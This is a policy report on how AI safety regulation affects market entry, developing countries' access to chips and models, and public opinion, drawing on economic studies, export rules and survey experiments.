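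Opening a market does not always help customers. In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, MacKay and Mercadal found that prices rose after American states deregulated electricity, because companies raised their markups by more than their costs fell.

Congress removed the controls on airline routes and fares but kept the safety rules. A new airline still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration before it could carry passengers, and dozens did. Amodei has proposed that agency as a model for AI. Its record suggests that a safety licence doesn't have to keep new companies out of a market, as long as officials judge only whether the applicant is safe. If they also judge whether the market needs another company, incumbents can use the process to keep the applicant out.

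### An exemption in France and a shortcut for generic drugs

Exemptions can protect small firms, but they can also discourage growth. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms over the threshold about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Later research suggested that some firms had under-reported their staff, so the effect on growth was probably smaller than it looked.

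American drug law is a better model of how to help entrants without dropping a safety test. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug often had to repeat the original clinical trials, even after the drug's patent had expired. The Hatch-Waxman Act let the company show instead that its version contained the same active ingredient and delivered it to the body in the same way. Generic drugs' share of American prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The act caused only part of that rise, because insurers and state laws also encouraged generics in those years.

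A similar shortcut could let a start-up that adapts a tested AI model rely on the original developer's tests. It would be harder to design because even modest retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, whereas a chemist can check that two pills are equivalent. The start-up would need to repeat at least the tests whose results its changes could affect.

### Which rules are likely to hurt entrants?

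These cases suggest several features to look for in an AI law:

| Feature of the rule | Case in which it hurt entrants or growing firms | Where it appears in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to firms of every size, and small firms pay nearly as much as large ones | Small app developers under the GDPR | The EU's rules for high-risk uses |
| Newcomers need permission, and officials consider whether the market needs them | Airlines before 1978 | Not in the main laws; proposed licences would require permission, but on safety grounds |
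| Customers share responsibility for their suppliers' compliance | Websites' suppliers under the GDPR | Duties on employers and banks that use high-risk systems |
| Companies can't tell what compliance requires | Venture investment under the GDPR | Unclear categories of high-risk use; unclear duties for companies that fine-tune large models |
| Each entrant must repeat expensive tests | Generic drugs before 1984 | Possible if every adapted model needs its own full assessment |
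| Heavy duties begin suddenly at a certain size | French labour law | Audits that begin at a revenue or spending threshold |

The GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles Europeans' data, while most frontier safety laws apply to only a few companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost none of the features in the table, so the GDPR studies are a poor guide to their effects.

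The GDPR is a much better guide to the EU's high-risk AI rules, which have several of these features. An employer that is responsible for how it uses recruitment software may prefer a well-known supplier, just as websites kept Google. The effect of the AI rules could be smaller because they mainly raise costs, while the GDPR also reduced many start-ups' revenue by restricting the data they relied on for advertising income. But it could be larger because a quality management system costs far more than a typical app developer would have spent on privacy compliance.

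The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules gives start-ups more time, but experience with the GDPR suggests that time alone may not help much. Websites had two years to prepare for the GDPR, but three quarters of the initial cut in suppliers came within about two days of the deadline. The delay will be more useful if regulators publish clear standards well before December 2027, so that small suppliers can show cautious customers that they comply.

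## What limits developing countries' access to AI

The complaint that rich countries withhold AI in the name of safety covers several kinds of access. A government may want chips to train its own models, a bank may want the strongest available model to search its software for flaws, and a rural clinic may need only an ordinary chatbot. Each faces different obstacles, and safety policy causes only some of them.

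### The caps that never applied

The most ambitious attempt to control who gets AI chips came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued a rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then sorted countries into three groups:

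- **Eighteen allies and partners**, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Their companies could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. No low-income country was on this list.
- **Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau.** The existing near-ban stayed in place. It was aimed mainly at China and Russia, but the embargo list also includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti and South Sudan.
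- **Everyone else**, from Poland and Israel to India, Brazil and Kenya. These countries could buy chips up to a cap.

The caps used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limits for the third group convert roughly as follows:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100 chips |
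|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| An approved data-centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials would presume in favour of granting ordinary licences until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Small orders and approved companies' chips did not count towards the cap. American cloud companies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least half of their advanced chips in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. A company with two million such chips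 could therefore put 140,000 in one of those countries, nearly three times the country's cap.

These limits would have mattered to a few ambitious countries, but much less in Africa. India's public computing scheme alone now offers more than 38,000 chips, though of several types. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced plans in 2025 for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 more across Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Even if all of those had gone to one country, they would have used less than a third of its cap.

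The caps were also looser than they appeared. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for training costs, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The bureau meant the caps to keep countries behind the frontier, but it set them expecting the largest training runs to keep growing quickly.

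The rule's provisions were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and America's partners over the rule's effects. But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left buyers unsure which parts still applied.

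### The chip rules in force now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, replaced the Diffusion Rule with narrower controls and formally cancelled the worldwide licence requirement. It still requires licences for three groups of countries that the United States considers a risk, including China, Egypt and Pakistan. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials think chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Most countries in Africa and Latin America need no licence.

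The worry that exported chips will be diverted to China has some basis. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. But requiring licences for exports to a whole country also burdens buyers there who have no connection with China.

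Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement in those five countries if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one and wait. This is close to a textbook case of a rule that raises rivals' costs. It protects incumbents more directly than any of the frontier safety laws do, although it is an export control and does not regulate how safely AI is developed.

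The rule also covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100 chips, added up across linked data centres. Hardly any company in Haiti or South Sudan would rent that much alone, but the threshold appears to apply to all customers from embargoed countries together. A start-up from a poor embargoed country could therefore count towards the same total as a large Chinese company, and a cautious provider might turn it away.

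### Safety, security or rivalry?

Safety was one of the reasons for the Diffusion Rule, though probably not the main one. The bureau argued that letting the largest clusters spread in stages would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. It also warned that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. But it put at least as much weight on keeping advanced AI from foreign militaries and preserving American leadership in the technology. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

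The reasons for the November rule are more clearly about China and other adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the risks as better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A Malaysian laboratory that tested its models thoroughly would still need a licence for its chips, while an American company in Malaysia that tested nothing would not. A rule mainly about safe development would have required a licence only from the American company.

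Commercial interests also affect access. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and sales cannot use up manufacturing capacity that those customers need.

Export controls and safety policy are still linked by more than timing. People who put risk first take misuse by a hostile state seriously, and some of them want these controls. In November Amodei again asked the United States to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Someone in Brasília who now needs a licence can reasonably blame a general anxiety about powerful AI, but repealing every frontier safety law would not speed up delivery of the chips.

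### Models released to selected organisations

Restricted models are a much clearer case of withholding access for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

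The first partners were mostly American companies, according to NDTV's *India joins select countries with access to Anthropics' Claude Mythos Preview*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and extended the programme to industries such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and required each to meet its security standards. India is the only developing country among those NDTV names, which also include Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

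Rich countries were also left out at first. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* describes a dispute with the European Union, whose cybersecurity agency was not a founding partner and had to negotiate for access. Britain's testing institute, by contrast, already had trusted status. Established relationships with Anthropic and the American government seem to have mattered more than national income.

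People outside the programme still gain something from it. When a partner fixes widely used software, a hospital in Kampala that installs the update is safer too. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a payment system that a bank in Dhaka wrote for itself. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced cyberdefence tools, and about 200 had been invited by June. It also expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The delay is therefore most dangerous for organisations that get access after attackers do, and many of those will be in poorer countries.

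Anthropic could reduce this disadvantage without releasing the model to everyone. For example, it could give national cyber response teams in developing countries access to the model and let them scan software for local banks and utilities. Anthropic has said it intends to expand much further abroad.

The US government cut off access far more abruptly that same month. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, mostly to vetted organisations, and Fable 5, which anyone could use. DW reported that within days the government ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic then disabled them for every customer, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* says the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow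 and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position.

Anthropic's Fable models are on public sale again, and older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the block. But any company in Lagos or Jakarta that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight because of an order from a government it could not vote for or easily sue. The government cited safety, but its order restricted access by nationality, even though an American criminal could have misused the flaw as easily as a foreign one.

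### Electricity, prices and language

At a basic level, using AI requires a power supply, an internet connection, enough money and a model that works in a language the user knows. Most people in developing countries who do not use AI have never encountered an export licence or a restricted model. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) looks beyond AI's capabilities to what inhibits or promotes its use in the Global South.

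Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries, about 16% of the world's countries, had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations use for AI work. A country without an AI data centre can rent computing power abroad, but it pays in foreign currency, and its hospitals may not be allowed to send patients' records overseas.

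In 2023, 666 million people had no electricity, according to the World Bank and other international agencies, and about 85% of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The UN's telecommunications agency estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones. A data centre cluster of 50,000 H100 AI chips draws about 70 megawatts with its cooling, a heavy load for a small national grid.

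A $20 monthly chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, which is about 0.3% of income per person in the United States and 11% in Kenya. Free versions usually have lower limits, and users still have to pay for a phone and data.

**Language.** Companies charge for AI by the token, and many models are built to split English text into few tokens. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. Users of the languages that need more tokens pay more, wait longer and can fit less into one request. Developers can narrow this gap without any change in policy. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that Gujarati text needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than before and Hindi 2.9 times fewer. Languages with little written material online are harder to support, because models also have less text to learn from.

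**Skills.** The World Bank and its partners estimated in 2022 that 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text. Voice assistants that understand the local language may help people who read poorly. Organisations also need specialists, but a good engineer in Accra can often earn more working remotely for a foreign company.

These obstacles reinforce each other. Companies hesitate to build data centres where power cuts are frequent, and developers hesitate to improve a model's Hausa if few Hausa speakers can pay to use it.

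### Open-weight models as a way round

An open-weight model removes some of these obstacles because people can use it without an account that a foreign company or government can close. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Many of the best open-weight models now come from China.

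Developers in poorer countries already build on open-weight models. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 into a pair of models called Sunflower, which cover more than 30 Ugandan languages. Large American developers had little commercial reason to build such models. Singapore's national AI programme also based a version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen. A Chilean-led group built Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, on an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama.

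Microsoft's estimates suggest that ordinary users have turned to Chinese AI as well. In late 2025 it put the share of DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot, at roughly 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Niger, well above its share in most rich countries. These figures are approximate, because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and cannot observe all use. They also don't measure independence from foreign providers. A student who uses DeepSeek's app depends on a Chinese company's servers, much as a ChatGPT user depends on an American company's. Only people who run the model on other machines avoid relying on DeepSeek's servers.

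Larger models need more equipment to run. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Sunflower, fits in about 16 gigabytes of memory if each parameter is compressed to four bits, so a good gaming computer can run it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. At eight bits each, it needs at least nine H100 chips just to hold the model, which would cost about $270,000 at $30,000 apiece. A university or a bank could perhaps afford that, but a village clinic could not and would have to rent access.

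What would limits on these models do? The main laws do not ban them, and even the Diffusion Rule exempted them from its controls on exporting model weights. Stricter proposals would work in different ways:

- **An American ban on publishing dangerous models** would remove future American alternatives. It would not bind Chinese developers or recall copies that people had already downloaded, so developing countries would probably become more dependent on China.
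- **A ban on trade in AI with China**, which Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025, could force American sites such as Hugging Face to stop offering Chinese models. Ugandan developers could still get them from Chinese sites, with more trouble.
- **An agreement between the United States and China to restrict publication** would have by far the largest effect, because those two countries produce most of the strong open-weight models. It is also the version that would do most to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

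The last proposal is the safety measure that could seriously limit access in poorer countries. Its effect would depend on where governments set the limit. Sunflower and most medical, farming and translation tools can use models far less capable than one that can help someone make a weapon, so a limit on only the most dangerous models would not affect them. The effect would grow if useful local products came to need models above the limit.

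Chip controls may already affect these countries indirectly, including African countries that need no licence to buy chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than a shortage of money. If the controls slow Chinese developers, as intended, they also slow the development of the free models that Ugandan and Ethiopian developers use. The November rule on remote access also makes it harder for Chinese companies to train models in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

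### Comparing the obstacles

One way to compare the obstacles is to imagine removing each of them while leaving the others in place.

| If this disappeared | What would change in developing countries |
|---|---|
| American chip controls | Companies in Brazil, Malaysia or Egypt could build large clusters sooner. Most African countries would notice little directly, though Chinese open-weight models might improve faster. |
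| Restrictions on models such as Mythos | Banks, hospitals and utilities could search their own software for flaws. So could criminals. |
| Poor power, high prices and weak language support | Hundreds of millions more people could use AI, including models that are already free. |
| Proposed limits on open-weight models | Nothing would change yet, because the strictest proposals are not law. |

People in a rich country with good internet connections can use AI heavily even when chip controls apply to their country, because they can reach models that run elsewhere. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world and more than twice the American share of about 28%. At that time the Emirates needed licences for advanced chips, while Kenya and Nigeria did not and had much lower use. Microsoft put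 use at about 14% across the Global South, compared with 25% in the Global North.

That comparison is weak evidence about the ability to build AI. Getting a chip licence can be the deciding obstacle for a government that wants to train a large model at home, or for a local cloud company that wants to compete with Amazon. Only a few countries are in this position, but they include Brazil and Indonesia, which together have about 500 million people. Their complaint about exclusion is strong, but it is mainly about American security policy.

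### Has opportunity-first policy widened access?

The Trump administration removed the caps that would have applied to India, Kenya and most other developing countries, which is the best evidence that putting opportunity first can widen access. But the caps had not yet constrained anyone, so removing them mostly prevented a future limit. When it then saw threats to security, the same administration imposed the licences on Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil and ordered the block on Fable 5, so its speeches about opportunity were a poor guide to its actions.

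The main US programme for spreading AI began with an executive order in July 2025, whose stated aim was to preserve American leadership and reduce dependence on adversaries' technology. The order asked the Commerce Department to invite groups of American companies to propose complete export packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, with help from government loans and guarantees. A package could suit a country that has money but few specialists, because one group of suppliers would make everything work together, but switching suppliers later could be expensive. Loans do not help much where people cannot afford the service the data centre provides.

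In New Delhi in February 2026, the administration added a plan to send Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills to partner countries. This would help with a shortage of skilled people, which chips cannot fix, although volunteers leave after a year or two. Companies made larger promises. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. The Indian groups Reliance and Adani together promised about $210 billion, mostly for data centres in India and the energy to run them. Companies often revise multi-year plans like these. They also invest where there is a market, so their spending will do more for cities like Mumbai than for poorer countries like Malawi.

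Competition for customers has widened access more immediately. OpenAI made one of its paid ChatGPT plans free for a year in India from November 2025, and DeepSeek's models are free to download. Light regulation may have helped these companies grow, but frontier safety laws like California's would not have stopped either offer.

In 2026, the clearest official expansion of access to American chips was for one of the world's richer countries, the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gave the Emirati government and approved companies licence-free access from 10 July, citing military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Two approved companies based in the Emirates must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their access.

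## Whether framing changes public opinion

Politicians, companies and campaigners choose a framing partly because they expect it to change what voters want. Researchers have tested whether it does by randomly assigning people different texts about AI and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the texts. In most of these experiments, framing changed opinion a little, and warnings changed it more than promises did.

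### Reading one side

Very short texts have hardly any effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed some Americans a single sentence about AI's promise or its dangers, sometimes with a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the frightening one.

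Longer texts change opinion more. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words. One article described how AI would improve health care, jobs, education and public safety, and the other how it would harm them. On a seven-point scale, the warning lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the hopeful article raised it by only 0.24. The warning also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the hopeful article did not measurably reduce it.

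A flaw in that experiment could have distorted these numbers. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so nobody was dropped from it this way. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

In the largest experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. These participants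 had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, so a voter who hears both sides may want more government action than one who hears neither. The results were similar in all three countries.

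Environmental arguments produced a similar pattern. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text about how AI saves energy, a short text about how much energy it uses, or no text. They measured most answers on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.

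The effects on support for regulation were much smaller. The paper's abstract lists lower support among the effects of positive messages, but the full results are weaker. Overall, positive texts lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was significant only when the text was attributed to a journalist, not when it was attributed to a scientist. Negative texts raised support by a significant 5.4 points.

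| Text | Effect of the hopeful version on support for government action | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| News article on AI and daily life (seven-point scale) | No clear effect | +0.21 points |
| Politician's statement on jobs (share wanting intervention) | −2.6 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |
| Short text on energy (scale from −100 to 100) | −4.2 points, not significant | +5.4 points |

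These results give little reason to expect that talk of cures and growth will turn voters against safety rules. People can think better of a technology and still want government to check it, as most passengers do with aircraft.

The opportunity framing worked better when applied to a specific proposal. In the energy experiment, the positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points and made people more interested in buying an AI thermostat. Part of this effect probably came from the text closely matching the questions, since it was about saving energy in buildings. The negative text was about AI in general and did not make people less interested in buying the thermostat.

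### Fear and hope

In a master's student's experiment, 1,200 Americans read either one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or no article. The first article focused on the danger, the second focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third began with the danger and ended on a hopeful note.

The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk of an AI catastrophe the highest score, compared with 2% in the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were too small to be reliable. Readers found the hopeful article more credible, and those who read it were more likely to think that regulation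 would work.

The student tested many outcomes and wrote only one article of each kind, so some feature other than tone may have made an article persuasive. Still, the result makes sense, because someone who is terrified of AI but thinks nothing can be done has little reason to support a new agency and may prefer to stop development altogether.

### Extinction and present harms

Critics who accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction as a distraction assume that people who worry more about AI's distant risks will worry less about its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

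Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five headlines with opening lines or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, their readers also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms.

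In the second experiment, however, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's rating of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the earlier result was probably chance, but a small effect remains possible.

In the experiments described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. Gilardi concluded that public debate need not be "either-or". His experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. They are weaker evidence about legislators and newspaper editors, who have limited time and page space.

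### Which warnings make people act?

Campaigners want people to sign petitions and call their representatives, which takes more than concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would most move them to act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

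Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced.

The method forces a ranking, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. The survey also lacked a control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that any of them made people more likely to act. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one could lower a theme's score considerably. One line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about average.

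Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and better than messages about extinction. This result is useful to people who put risk first, because an engineered pathogen is easier to picture than a machine takeover.

The organisations behind this study have a stake in the subject. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one works for the campaign agency Blue State, and one works for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

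### What Americans think now

Most Americans already lean towards caution. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

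About half of respondents also thought it very or extremely important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. If eight in ten rated human control that highly and half rated innovation that highly, at least three in ten must have given both that rating. Many voters therefore do not see safety and opportunity as the rivals that politicians describe in their speeches.

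Democrats and Republicans differ little on whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found around the end of May that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought it was.

The pattern by age is less clear, because it depends on the question asked. In the spring, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that young adults were the most negative about AI, with 53% of people aged 18 to 29 holding a negative view, compared with 32% of those over 65. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks. It found the reverse pattern, with 41% of those aged 18 to 34 more concerned, compared with 73% of those over 65.

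The two surveys reached different kinds of people, which may explain part of the gap. People can also dislike AI without feeling threatened by it, for example because it fills the internet with rubbish. Gallup (2026) supports the view that young people have become more negative about AI. The share of adults under 30 who think it does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

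### How a pollster's wording moves support

The AI Policy Institute favours regulation of advanced AI and uses polls to argue for it, though it describes its research as independent. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and asked about federal oversight in eight different ways. Six of them show how much the wording mattered:

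| Choice offered | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose national-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

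Support varied by 19 percentage points, much more than the change any of the experimental texts produced. Part of the variation reflects real differences between the policies, since a person can reasonably want standards without wanting the government to write them. A majority favored oversight every time, however, so wording affected only the size of that majority.

The majority in the top row is larger than it would be against a fairer alternative. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option for no regulation made users responsible for anything illegal. Few advocates of permissionless innovation would accept that description of their position, since Thierer and others would also keep developers subject to consumer protection and product liability law. The choice between formal review and a light touch is closer to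 the actual dispute.

The same poll shows that support for a proposal can depend on the alternative offered. 57% of voters preferred to ban a local data centre when the other choice was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the other choice was a centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. A campaigner could truthfully publish the first number to suggest that voters reject data centres, or the second to suggest that many would accept one with conditions.

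The poll also covered preemption. Only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them continue indefinitely. These answers show little support for a plain block on state laws, such as the one that failed in 2025. They are much weaker evidence of opposition to the FRONTIER Act, which would replace some state laws with federal ones.

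### Differences between countries

Polls that ask about one thing at a time let people support everything. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, so they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

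People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and war. Despite this clear preference for safety, many people chose innovation when they liked the rest of the proposal.

The lean toward safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant. Modi's claim that India sees fortune in AI and not fear therefore reflects a real difference from the West, but Indians in the survey still preferred safety on balance.

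The study gives less support to the idea that people in developing countries want governments to take control of AI. Brazilians slightly preferred regulation by technology companies themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may turn to companies where they doubt the state can manage a complex technology. But Brazilians, Indians and South Africans favoured international rules over national ones, which fits their governments' calls for a larger part in writing international rules. Americans had no clear preference between the two, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

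People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Legislators and executives mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how cautious the public is.

### Why an effect in a survey may not reach a law

An experiment measures opinion minutes after someone has read a text. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months later and found no difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's full effect if it had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government also happened between the two surveys. Repeating a message might make its effect last longer, as advertisers assume, but one speech or article is unlikely to change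 anyone's mind permanently.

In the same study, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions about AI, but only about 3% of the sample did so when they got the link at the end. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition by about three percentage points. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign, even though it increased demand for government intervention.

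A majority can also support a policy for years without it becoming law if few people base their votes on it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Politicians can no longer safely ignore AI, though. By October 2026 data centres had become a prominent issue in major American races, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterms. But none of these later polls included a ranking of AI against war or unemployment, so it may still rank low.

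### Events and messages

The clearest shift in American opinion came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52% in Pew Research Center's surveys. ChatGPT spread during those months, and the open letters about pausing AI and preventing extinction appeared, so the surveys don't show how much of the rise came from people's experience of AI and how much from what they were told about it. The share then hardly moved, at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), although politicians spent much of that period promoting AI's opportunities.

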